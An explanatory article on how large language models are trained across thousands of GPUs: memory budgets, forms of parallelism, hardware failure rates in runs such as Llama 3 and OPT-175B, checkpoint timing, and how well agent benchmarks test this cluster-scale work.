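# Testing AI agents on distributed training and on diagnosing failures in large training runs

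## How a model is trained across thousands of GPUs, and what agents are usually tested on

Distributed training means training one neural network on many processors at the same time. Every large language model is trained this way. A company uses thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning) to train one model for weeks or months. Engineers decide how to divide the model among the GPUs, watch the run, and repair it when hardware breaks or the calculations go wrong.

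AI agents might take over some of this work. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a code editor or dashboards, over many steps to finish a task. Since 2024, researchers have published many tests of how well agents do machine-learning research. Most of these tests run on one GPU or one machine, and agents now do very well on some of them. How well those results predict an agent's performance on the cluster team's job depends on what difficulties a cluster adds.

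### Why the model does not fit

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights. For each weight, the computer calculates a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. The weights, gradients and averages normally stay in GPU memory for the whole run.

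The usual count of that memory goes back to *ZeRO* (2019). It assumes mixed precision: the heavy arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers for speed, while the optimizer keeps 32-bit numbers so that small updates do not vanish in rounding. Per parameter, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes it, that makes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two averages, so 16 bytes in all. (A figure of 14 also circulates, for instance in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Distributed GPU Computing*, a set of workshop slides. It leaves out the gradients.)

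For a model with 70 billion parameters the sum is

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 1.12 × 10¹² bytes, or about 1.1 TB.

NVIDIA's H100, a common training GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Fourteen of them would be exactly full, with no room for activations. These are the intermediate results that the GPU must keep from its pass through the model to calculate gradients afterwards. Activations take more memory as the amount of text processed at once grows, and engineers often discard some and recompute them later to save space.

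Much smaller models can also run out of memory. In *Tevatron Meets Megatron*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to train an 8-billion-parameter model with a full copy on each GPU and ran out of memory, even on H200s with 141 GB each. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 128 GB of that, which leaves too little for activations.

### Links and collective operations

So the model has to go on several GPUs, which have to exchange data. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs joined by fast links. Traffic between nodes goes over a slower network. Harvard FAS Research Computing reports that each GPU in its four-GPU H100 nodes can send 75 GB per second to each of its three neighbours, or 225 GB per second in total, but only 50 GB per second to GPUs in other nodes. Much of the skill in distributed training is in keeping the heaviest traffic within nodes.

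Most of the traffic between GPUs consists of collective operations, in which every GPU in a group must take part before any can continue. If four GPUs hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, an all-reduce with addition leaves each holding 10, while an all-gather leaves each holding the whole list. A reduce-scatter adds up arrays from all the GPUs and leaves each with a different slice of the total. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends each of the others a different piece of data.

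An all-reduce is equivalent to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In the common ring algorithm, the GPUs pass pieces of the array around a circle, and each of the N GPUs sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the array. This factor approaches 2 as N grows but never exceeds it, so very large groups are not limited by the volume of traffic per GPU. They are difficult to run because one late or dead GPU leaves all the others waiting.

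### Ways of dividing the work

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, the set of training examples used for one update. Once per update, the GPUs average their gradients with an all-reduce so that every copy is updated identically. Much of this communication can overlap with computation, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the GPU is still computing those of earlier layers. The network between nodes is fast enough for this. But because data parallelism splits only the examples, each GPU still needs the full 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

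Sharded data parallelism removes the duplicates. Its best-known forms are ZeRO, which has three stages, and FSDP, the version built into PyTorch. At stage 1, each of N GPUs keeps only its share of the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter. Stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 the weights. Each GPU's memory per parameter falls from 16 bytes to 4 + 12/N at stage 1, 2 + 14/N at stage 2 and 16/N at stage 3, which follows from the formulas in *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023). For 70 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, that means 293 GB, 155 GB and 17.5 GB per GPU, so only stage 3 fits on 80 GB chips.

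Stage 3 requires more communication than plain data parallelism. A GPU that holds a sixty-fourth of each layer must collect the rest by all-gather just before it uses the layer, and again in the backward pass, which raises total traffic by about half. Stage 3 can run between nodes as long as each layer involves enough computation to overlap with the transfer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a second limit in *MOLT*, a training framework from NVIDIA. ZeRO's third stage splits the storage of each layer across GPUs, but not its arithmetic, so each GPU must still assemble every layer in full and run its sequences through it from beginning to end.

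Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic by cutting the weight matrices inside each layer into pieces and having each GPU multiply by its own piece. The GPUs must then add up their partial results before the next operation can start, which typically takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For example, suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model is split over eight GPUs and trained on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, there are 320 all-reduces of 134 MB each, and each GPU sends about 75 GB. This takes a third of a second at 225 GB per second and a second and a half at 50 GB per second, while the arithmetic takes the eight GPUs roughly one second. Tensor parallelism therefore almost always stays inside a node, where the links between GPUs are faster.

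Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of consecutive layers, called stages, and puts each stage on a different set of GPUs. Each stage passes its activations to the next. Only neighbouring stages communicate, and they send little data, so the slow network is adequate. However, some GPUs sit idle, because the last stage has to wait for the first activations to arrive and the first stage finishes early. With p stages and a batch split into m micro-batches, the simplest schedule leaves GPUs idle for (p−1)/(m+p−1) of the time, or 18 percent for 8 stages and 32 micro-batches. Better schedules reduce the idle time but require more complicated code.

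The last two forms of parallelism suit mixture-of-experts models and long sequences. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs, so each of these layers needs one all-to-all to carry tokens to their experts and another to bring the results back. Engineers prefer to keep this traffic inside a node, but they can't with the largest models. Hu and colleagues' published recipe for a 753-billion-parameter model, for example, spreads the experts over 256 GPUs in 32 nodes. Context parallelism splits a single long sequence's tokens across GPUs. Since a token's meaning depends on the tokens before it, the GPUs must exchange the vectors (keys and values) that the model uses to look back at earlier tokens. Fast links help, though a long sequence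 also requires a lot of computation, and the transfers can run during that computation.

Real runs combine several of these, and the resulting division of weights, gradients, optimizer state and computation among GPUs is called the sharding plan. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the degree of data parallelism is the total number of GPUs divided by the product of the tensor and pipeline degrees, and expert parallelism subdivides the data-parallel group. In their measurements with the same data-parallel layout, sharding only the optimizer state finished a pass through the data about 4 percent faster than sharding everything, but used twice the peak memory. Whether the extra speed is worth the memory depends on the model, the sequence length and the hardware.

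### One training step

*Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (2026) describes a run with a fairly simple layout on 2,048 A100 GPUs, arranged in 256 nodes of eight. It uses tensor parallelism within each node, data parallelism across nodes, and no pipeline parallelism. If the model has 70 billion parameters and the optimizer state is also sharded across nodes, each GPU holds 17.5 GB of weights, 17.5 GB of gradients and less than half a gigabyte of optimizer state. This fits into 80 GB with room for activations.

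Each training step uses a batch of about 4 million tokens. Each node processes one sequence at a time. If the sequences are 4,096 tokens long, the 256 nodes together process about a million tokens per round, so they run four rounds and add up the gradients before updating the model's weights. With sequences of 16,000 tokens, one round is enough.

In the forward pass, the eight GPUs of a node run their sequence through the layers together, performing all-reduces along the way. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Everyone on the team watches the loss, because a falling loss means better predictions.

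The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and produces the gradients. After the last round, a reduce-scatter averages them across the 256 nodes and leaves each GPU with the slice for which it keeps optimizer state. The software then computes the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared gradients and measures the overall size of the update before the optimizer scales it. This takes a collective operation because no GPU holds all the gradients. If the norm exceeds a set limit, the software usually scales all the gradients down by the same factor. Engineers also watch the norm for signs of instability.

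Each GPU then applies Adam to its slice, rounds the new weights to 16 bits, and shares them with the others in an all-gather. At 50 GB per second, the reduce-scatter and the all-gather would each add about a third of a second if they did not overlap with computation. All copies of the model then match again, and the next batch can start. The run used about 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.25 million steps, and each step requires all 2,048 GPUs.

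The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the full training state from which the run can restart. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the master weights and Adam's averages alone take up 840 GB. The checkpoint must also record how far the run has got through the data.

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into arithmetic the model itself requires. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward. If 1,024 H100s train the 70-billion-parameter model at a million tokens per second, they do 4.2 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. Their combined peak is about 1.01 × 10¹⁸, so utilization is 41 percent. The rest is lost to waiting for collectives, idle pipeline stages, moving data in and out of memory, and recomputing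 activations.

Large training runs depend on more than dividing the model well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how progress depended on the way model execution interacted with workload placement, data delivery and failure recovery, and how the team had to keep large jobs running through hardware and software failures.

### What the tests provide

The table gives the hardware and time that some well-known tests allow an agent for one task.

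| Test | Published | GPUs per task | Time per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2024 | at most 8 H100s, one machine | 8 hours | METR |
| MLE-bench | 2024 | 1 A10 | 24 hours | Chan and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 2025 | 1 A10 | 12 hours | Starace and colleagues |
| AIRS-Bench | 2026 | 1 H200 | 24 hours | *AI Research Preference Models* |
| PostTrainBench | March 2026 | 1 H100 | 10 hours | Rank and colleagues |
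| Infrathon | November 2026 | 1 H100 in the worked example | 12 or 24 hours | Hu and colleagues |
| Singularity-Bench, three training tasks | November 2026 | 4 GB300s, one node | 12 hours | Zhou and colleagues |
| Singularity-Bench, cluster task | November 2026 | 16 GB300s, four nodes | 4 hours | Zhou and colleagues |

The first three are now out of date, at least as measures of what agents can do. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, gave agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and the best agent at the time won a medal in 16.9 percent of them. They also tested GPT-4o on different hardware. It won medals in 8.7 percent of competitions with the standard single GPU, 10.2 percent with two and 9.1 percent with none. These differences are within the margin of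 error, and the researchers found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. A 2024 model's habits don't show the limits of today's agents. The result is more informative about the tasks, because having a GPU made no measurable difference to how well that agent did on them.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. It excludes papers that needed distributed training across several nodes, so that others can run the test on one machine. This is sensible, but it means the benchmark does not test multi-node training. The scripts that agents wrote to reproduce the results ran for five and a half minutes on average.

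*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model to improve on a given benchmark by further training. The base models have at most 4 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest need 64 GB, which just fits on the one 80 GB GPU provided, so the agent never has to split anything across GPUs. The best agent scored 23.2 percent in March, against 51.1 percent for the developers' own finished versions of the models. By November, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 32.9 percent in runs reported in *TrainExplorer* (2026), still with one such GPU and ten hours. Rank and colleagues concede that their budget does not reflect distributed training.

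Cost explains much of this. At the assumed price of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, a ten-hour run costs up to about $30, and the full set of 28 costs about $840. The same ten hours on 2,048 GPUs would cost $51,000 to $61,000 per run, which few academic groups can pay to test an agent.

Most of the newer tests are also small. *1GC-7RC* (2026) is named for its single graphics card, and *ResearchGym* (2026) presents single-GPU access as a feature. Among the exceptions, the environment in *InnovatorBench* (2025) lets an agent control several machines at once, and *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 32 accelerators for serving models, but at most two nodes of eight GPUs for training.

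Giving agents more GPUs does not test whether they can manage a large machine either, if they can finish the task on modest hardware. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports rerunning research tasks on eight H100s instead of the original, weaker A6000s. The agent's scores fell by 0.24 on average. The paper concludes that computing power was not what held the agent back, which seems right for those tasks.

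The best evidence in favour of the agents comes from November 2026. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets 25 problems in speeding up AI infrastructure, and agents kept improving their solutions late into the 12 or 24 hours they were given. In the worked example, the agent has one GPU and the grader has seven. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tests for often relying on small models and single GPUs. In its pre-training task, the agent starts from a minimal codebase and designs and trains a language model on four GPUs, choosing the architecture, numerical precision and form of parallelism. The human baseline is a published recipe for a 1-billion-parameter model in Megatron-LM, a mature distributed-training library. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, matched or beat the human baseline on this task and on the other five.

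That result is strong evidence that an agent can write a good training system for one node. But the training state for a model of the baseline's size takes 16 GB, a small fraction of a single GB300's memory, so the agent doesn't have to choose among the forms of parallelism that a 70-billion-parameter model requires. The only task in the set that spans several nodes involves serving 28 finished models to users, so it doesn't test the collective operations that a training run depends on. The tasks also use little GPU time. Four GPUs running for twelve hours use 48 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 2,048 GPUs uses in 84 seconds, and hardware seldom fails in so few GPU-hours. It is therefore unclear what success on these tasks implies about an agent's ability to run a cluster.

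## Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs: why failures grow with the size of the cluster

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions during 54 days of that run. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected. One can use their rate to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter such a failure in a small test.

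| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU parts | 42 | 10.0% |
| Silent data corruption (wrong results without an error) | 6 | 1.4% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a host machine | 32 | 7.6% |
| Parts of the host machine | 21 | 5.0% |
| Timed-out collective operation, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
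| Other software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts, which don't match some of its printed percentages. The paper prints 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 interruptions is 35.3 percent, and the printed percentages add up to only about 95. Its total for all GPU problems, 58.7 percent, contains the same error, since the counts give 268 interruptions, or 64 percent. The paper also attributes about 78 percent of interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. By the counts, GPUs, host parts and unplanned maintenance make up 77 percent, and including network switches and cables would raise that to 85 percent.

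Despite these stops, the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other stops.

### From one GPU to the whole cluster

Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, so an unexpected interruption came every 3.1 hours on average. To apply this to other cluster sizes, suppose that each GPU, together with its share of the host machine and network, fails at a constant average rate λ and independently of the others. Suppose also that training is synchronous, so that one failure stops the whole job. The chance that one GPU runs for a time t without a fault is e^(−λt). The chance that all N GPUs do so is e^(−Nλt), the same as for a single device that fails N times as often. The mean time between interruptions, M, is therefore

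M(N) = 1/(Nλ) = M(1)/N.

For Llama 3, M(1) is 3.09 × 16,384, or about 50,700 GPU-hours. A single GPU would therefore run for almost six years between faults, which is quite reliable for such a complicated part. The cluster stops about every three hours because it has 16,384 GPUs.

The same rate gives the odds for an agent that works on a task for eight hours:

| GPUs | Expected interruptions | Chance of at least one |
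|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00016 | 0.016% |
| 8 | 0.0013 | 0.13% |
| 32 | 0.0051 | 0.50% |
| 2,048 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 16,384 | 2.6 | 92% |

The training tasks in Singularity-Bench use 48 GPU-hours each, so an evaluator would have to run about a thousand of them to expect one such interruption. At $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost between $127,000 and $152,000, far more than causing the fault on purpose.

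### How well the rate holds elsewhere

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested the scaling on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, with 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. For jobs of 32 to 4,096 GPUs, the time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. From this they project 1.8 hours between failures for a job of 16,384 GPUs. (They also report 7.9 hours for jobs of 1,024 GPUs, but the rate behind the projection implies about 29.) On RSC-1, infrastructure failures hit only 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 percent of the GPU time. Hardware failures are therefore a frequent problem mainly for the few users who run the largest jobs.

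Four later reports allow a comparison with Llama 3. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that keeps ByteDance's training jobs running. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, 480 of which were used for training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a log of pretraining on 6,144 GB300s.

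| Job or cluster | GPUs | Count | Mean time between | GPU-hours per interruption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 50,700 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| RSC-1 | jobs above 128 | 6.5 per 1,000 node-days | varies with job | 29,500 | Kokolis and colleagues |
| RSC-2 | jobs above 128 | 2.34 per 1,000 node-days | varies with job | 82,100 | Kokolis and colleagues |
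| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 155 in about 3 months | 14 hours | about 130,000 | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 94 in about 1 month | 8 hours | about 74,000 | Wan and colleagues |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 2.6 hours | about 83,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Korean B200 cluster | 480 | 23 in 1,294 hours | 56 hours | 27,000 | Lablup |
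| Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 4.7 hours | 28,900 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The conversions assume that all the GPUs worked throughout and, for Meta's recurring job, that each server holds eight. The sources also count interruptions differently. ByteDance's rows include only incidents that ByteRobust resolved and leave out manual restarts, while Beam's row counts every recovery. Even so, the GPU-hours per interruption vary only about fivefold across jobs whose GPU counts vary almost seventyfold. Llama 3's figure is a fair middle estimate.

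The two runs on NVIDIA's newest chips have the highest failure rates in the table, nearly twice Llama 3's. New hardware may be the reason, though both clusters were also new to their operators. Memory errors also rose in an earlier change of generation, from A100s to H100s. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a way to resume training on the same machines, cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, though they had only 2.4 times as much memory.

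The failure rate also changes over time on a single cluster. Within a year, RSC-1's rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. A driver bug was the main cause at one point, and a few nodes with bad network links were at another. Some of the measured rise came from new health checks, which detected failures that had previously gone unnoticed.

Failures can also hit many nodes at once or recur on the same few. Several power problems each made Reflection's entire fleet unusable, which would have stopped a job of any size. In Lablup's data, three of 63 nodes account for more than half of the times a node was left out of a large job, mostly because operators suspected it was slow. Restarting a job does little good if the scheduler keeps assigning it the same bad node. One 1,024-GPU job on Meta's research clusters failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off their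 GPUs 548 times.

The assumptions fit software bugs worst, because a bug in the training code can stop a run on one GPU as easily as a run on 16,384. Llama 3 had 54 interruptions from bugs in 54 days. If that rate did not depend on the size of the cluster, an eight-hour task on one GPU would have a 28 percent chance of being interrupted by a bug. The true figure for a small, stable program is surely much lower, but the tiny probabilities above apply only to hardware, and small tests do include software bugs.

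Estimates of how often a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted vary considerably. Llama 3's interruption rate implies once every 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate every 18 minutes, although the rate of their own 32,000-GPU job implies about every 50.

### Failures that need more than one GPU

Some failures cannot occur on a single GPU. The most common is a hang, in which one GPU never reaches a collective operation and the rest wait without reporting an error. A timer called a watchdog stops the job, typically after ten minutes to an hour. Of the 55,365 incidents ByteDance recorded over three months, across jobs of all sizes, 9.9 percent were hangs.

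The error message can be misleading because, as Kokolis and colleagues explain, the rank that reports the timeout (a rank is one process in the job, usually running one GPU) may be healthy. The rank at fault may have crashed, lost its network link, or still be loading data. A software bug can also make a network fault look like a hang. Reflection at first used a version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations, that did not register network card failures as errors, so a broken card stalled the job until the watchdog ended it.

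All ranks must also call the same collective operations in the same order. If one rank runs out of data a batch early and begins saving a checkpoint while the others start an all-reduce, neither operation can finish. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a job on 16 GPUs that deadlocked because of an imbalance of less than one percent. It hung for about three hours and wasted about 130 GPU-hours, including the progress lost since the last save. The team then added pre-launch checks that take 2.7 seconds in total. Because a fault like this needs only two nodes, a test of agents could include one on modest hardware.

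To find the source of a hang, engineers compare what the ranks are doing. ByteRobust collects stack traces, which list the functions each process is running, and groups identical ones. In one example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 had finished the backward pass and were waiting to combine gradients. Machine 15 was stuck in an all-gather, machine 14 was trying to send data, and machines 12 and 13 were waiting to receive data. Machines 12 to 15 formed one pipeline, so ByteRobust removed all four and restarted the job without working out which was broken. Salpekar and colleagues instead build a graph of which operations wait for which others, then use it to build a graph of which GPUs wait for which others, and follow that to the end.

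Stragglers are GPUs or nodes that work correctly but slowly. Suppose one GPU needs 1.1 seconds for arithmetic that takes the others 1.0. Every step then takes 1.1 seconds, and all the GPUs look equally slow. But the fast GPUs spend a tenth of a second of each step waiting in collective operations, while the slow one arrives last and waits for almost no time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore look for the GPU with the lowest total time in collectives, because searching for the slowest communication would point to the healthy GPUs.

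Lablup cites two production studies of slowdowns in training. In one, 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components and took about 35 percent longer on average. In the other, stragglers affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of GPU time, mainly because work was unevenly divided or processes paused at different times to free memory. Reflection avoided these staggered pauses by making all processes free memory together every 50 steps. Network congestion also slows training. *MCCL* (2026), which describes a communication library, cites measurements in which such slowdowns lasted 72 minutes on average.

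### How often to save a checkpoint

After most failures the job restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time itself. If saving stops training for a time δ and happens every T, it uses a share δ/T of the run. A failure falls on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the repeated work costs a share T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the Young–Daly interval:

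T = √(2δM), with a minimum loss of √(2δ/M).

For Llama 3's M of 186 minutes and a save that takes 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is 14 minutes and the loss is 7 percent. If a save took five minutes, as Kokolis and colleagues assume for Meta's research clusters, the best interval would be 43 minutes and the loss 23 percent. On one GPU with a 30-second save, the best interval is 29 hours, so an agent with an eight-hour task has no reason to guard against hardware faults.

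Lablup checked the formula against a real run. With M at 56.2 hours and each save taking 18 seconds, the best interval was 45 minutes, but the team saved every 134 minutes. As a result, the run lost 2.2 percent of its time instead of about 1.3 percent. The difference is small even though the interval was three times too long, which suggests that choosing the interval is not a demanding test of an agent. Better software is also making the choice less important. ByteRobust copies checkpoints to other machines while training continues, and can save at every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead.

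Restart time is harder to reduce. In Beam's pretraining, the median time from a failure to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and it took 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back to full speed. Larger clusters also take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues needed 17 seconds to set up the connections between 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, a cluster spends only 44 percent of its time training. They raise this to 80 percent by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, so that when one group fails, the others keep training.

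### What automatic restarts leave to do

An agent would arguably have little to do here. Llama 3 needed significant manual work in only three of 419 interruptions. In ByteDance's largest jobs, ByteRobust resolved 33 percent of failures by removing a machine that its checks had flagged and another 23 percent by retrying. One of ByteDance's dense-model runs reached 97 percent productive time. Salpekar and colleagues' tool for hangs takes under five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 trials. The engineers injected those faults in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, so the tool may do worse on unfamiliar faults. None of this requires a language model, which would probably be slower.

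*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026) describes a network design that spreads traffic over many paths and routes around broken links. OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest clusters, where many network failures that used to stop a job no longer do.

But the few remaining failures can take far longer to resolve. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang by hand, and more than eight hours running stress tests to find GPUs that gave wrong results. Leaving 16,384 GPUs idle for eight hours would waste about 131,000 GPU-hours, as much as 48 ten-minute restarts. Teams avoid much of this delay by removing every suspect machine and investigating later. ByteDance accepts removing about eight machines when one or two are faulty, and in one such case background testing took several days to find the defect. Isolating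 suspects quickly therefore helps the run more than diagnosing the fault correctly, which limits how much even an excellent diagnostician could add.

This approach fails when the cause isn't in a machine that the system can remove. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in a month of ByteDance's large jobs, 41 came from users' code and 21 from infrastructure. When the cause is unclear, ByteRobust tries remedies in order, including reverting to an earlier version of the code, and each wrong guess requires another restart.

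Simpler automation can get stuck. In Lablup's data, eight of 12 series of automatic retries failed, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix. In one series, 30 retries failed in a row. In another case, retries failed for hours because replaced hardware could not rejoin the cluster until someone renewed its GPU licences. An agent that read the logs after the second or third failure might well have noticed the problem. Today's agents seem better suited to common problems like these than to exotic ones.

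Other problems appear only at full scale or involve several teams. The Korean cluster had a storage bottleneck at 60 nodes that tests on two to four nodes had not revealed, and five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to find it. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, describes a firmware update that passed every component test but made a training benchmark 5 percent slower. The firmware team had expected and accepted the slowdown but hadn't told the people responsible for the performance tests. An agent could have explained the slowdown only with access to both teams' records.

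People also have to improve the automation. Reflection kept two people on call throughout its runs, and they recorded each failure and its remedy in a shared log. For the last fifth of the pretraining steps, the team relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes, including better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and stricter hardware checks. The share of time spent on work that the run kept rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent. On 6,144 GPUs, that increase equals about 28,000 GPU-hours a day. Much of this work is ordinary software engineering, which agents already do well, but choosing the right fixes depended on records of past failures on that cluster.

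## The OPT-175B logbook and other public records: can they become tests of diagnosis?

Most teams keep their records of past failures private, but a few have published theirs. In these records, engineers usually wrote down a symptom before they knew its cause and added the cause hours or weeks later. A test-maker could therefore show an agent the record up to the symptom and compare its diagnosis with what the engineers eventually found.

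### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, and released the engineers' logbook in 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the run used 992 A100 GPUs. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, the logbook has 114 pages and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The notes estimate that the job was training for only 52 to 59 percent of that time.

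Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, in which engineers paused the run, tested the nodes and removed the bad ones. The engineers replaced more than 100 hosts in two months, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. Manual and automatic restarts combined occurred about once every 14 hours, or every 14,000 GPU-hours. Per GPU, that is more than three times Llama 3's rate of interruptions.

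Many entries are only a few words long. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes "We need to swap out 68." and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where 12.52a is the number of a restart. The engineers also noted that idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour, about $2.50 per GPU. The short entries make poor tests of diagnosis because the alarm has already identified the node and the decision is almost always to replace it.

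The entries about the loss are more interesting. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, went through the runs by number in talks in 2022 and 2023.

In October 2021, five engineers were looking for settings that would work at full size. They made about ten false starts that month, Teague noted in a talk (*Has It Trained Yet?*, 2022). The loss was disappointing, so they changed the weight decay, gradient clipping and Adam settings. They then found a bug in their tensor-parallel code that had made some earlier comparisons worthless, and fixed it in run 6.

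In run 12, which began in mid-November, the loss repeatedly diverged. The team kept the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. To keep small gradients from rounding to zero, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. It lowers the factor when a gradient overflows and raises it after a series of steps without overflow. A factor falling towards zero means that gradients are overflowing step after step. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor tended to fall towards zero and the last layer's activations tended to jump in size. So they restarted from checkpoints at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank.

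They also tried to replace Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. In restarts 12.35 to 12.40 they did this by changing Adam's settings. Adam's update is

η · m / (√v + ε),

where m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square. If the setting β₁ is zero, m is just the current gradient g. If ε is 100, it is far larger than √v, so the update is roughly ηg/100, and multiplying η by 100 gives SGD. But the engineers later discovered that β₁ had never actually been set to zero, so the results were void. A real SGD attempt in restart 12.41 didn't help either, though it had a weight-decay bug and probably too low a learning rate.

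From restart 12.42 they went back to Adam and lowered the learning rate whenever the loss diverged. In units of 10⁻⁵, the peak rate went from 9 to 6, 5.4 and 4, briefly back up to 6, and then down to 4.5 and 3. The run recovered each time and reached its end. (Google's PaLM team instead rolled back and skipped some data.) We can't tell from these recoveries why the loss had diverged, so the entries are better suited to testing decisions than diagnosis.

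### The SmolLM3 restart

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. The team restarted the run from the beginning after a trillion tokens because of a bug in tensor parallelism.

The model was learning, but less well than expected. Engineers noticed only because they were carefully comparing its progress with a reference, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that all the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group had the same seed, the number from which each GPU generates random initial values for its share of the weights. The fix was to use `seed + tp_rank`, where `tp_rank` is the GPU's position in the group.

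To see why this matters, take a layer that is split across two GPUs. Each GPU has a slice A of the first weight matrix and a slice B of the second, and an all-reduce adds their results:

y = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂.

With the same seed, A₁ = A₂ and B₁ = B₂ at the start. The two halves then produce the same output and receive the same gradients, so the optimizer changes them identically and they remain copies. The layer takes as much memory and arithmetic as a correctly initialized one but has only half as many distinct neurons. In a real run, the halves can diverge, for example if the GPUs drop different activations at random. Either way, the run doesn't crash, its speed is normal, and its loss goes down.

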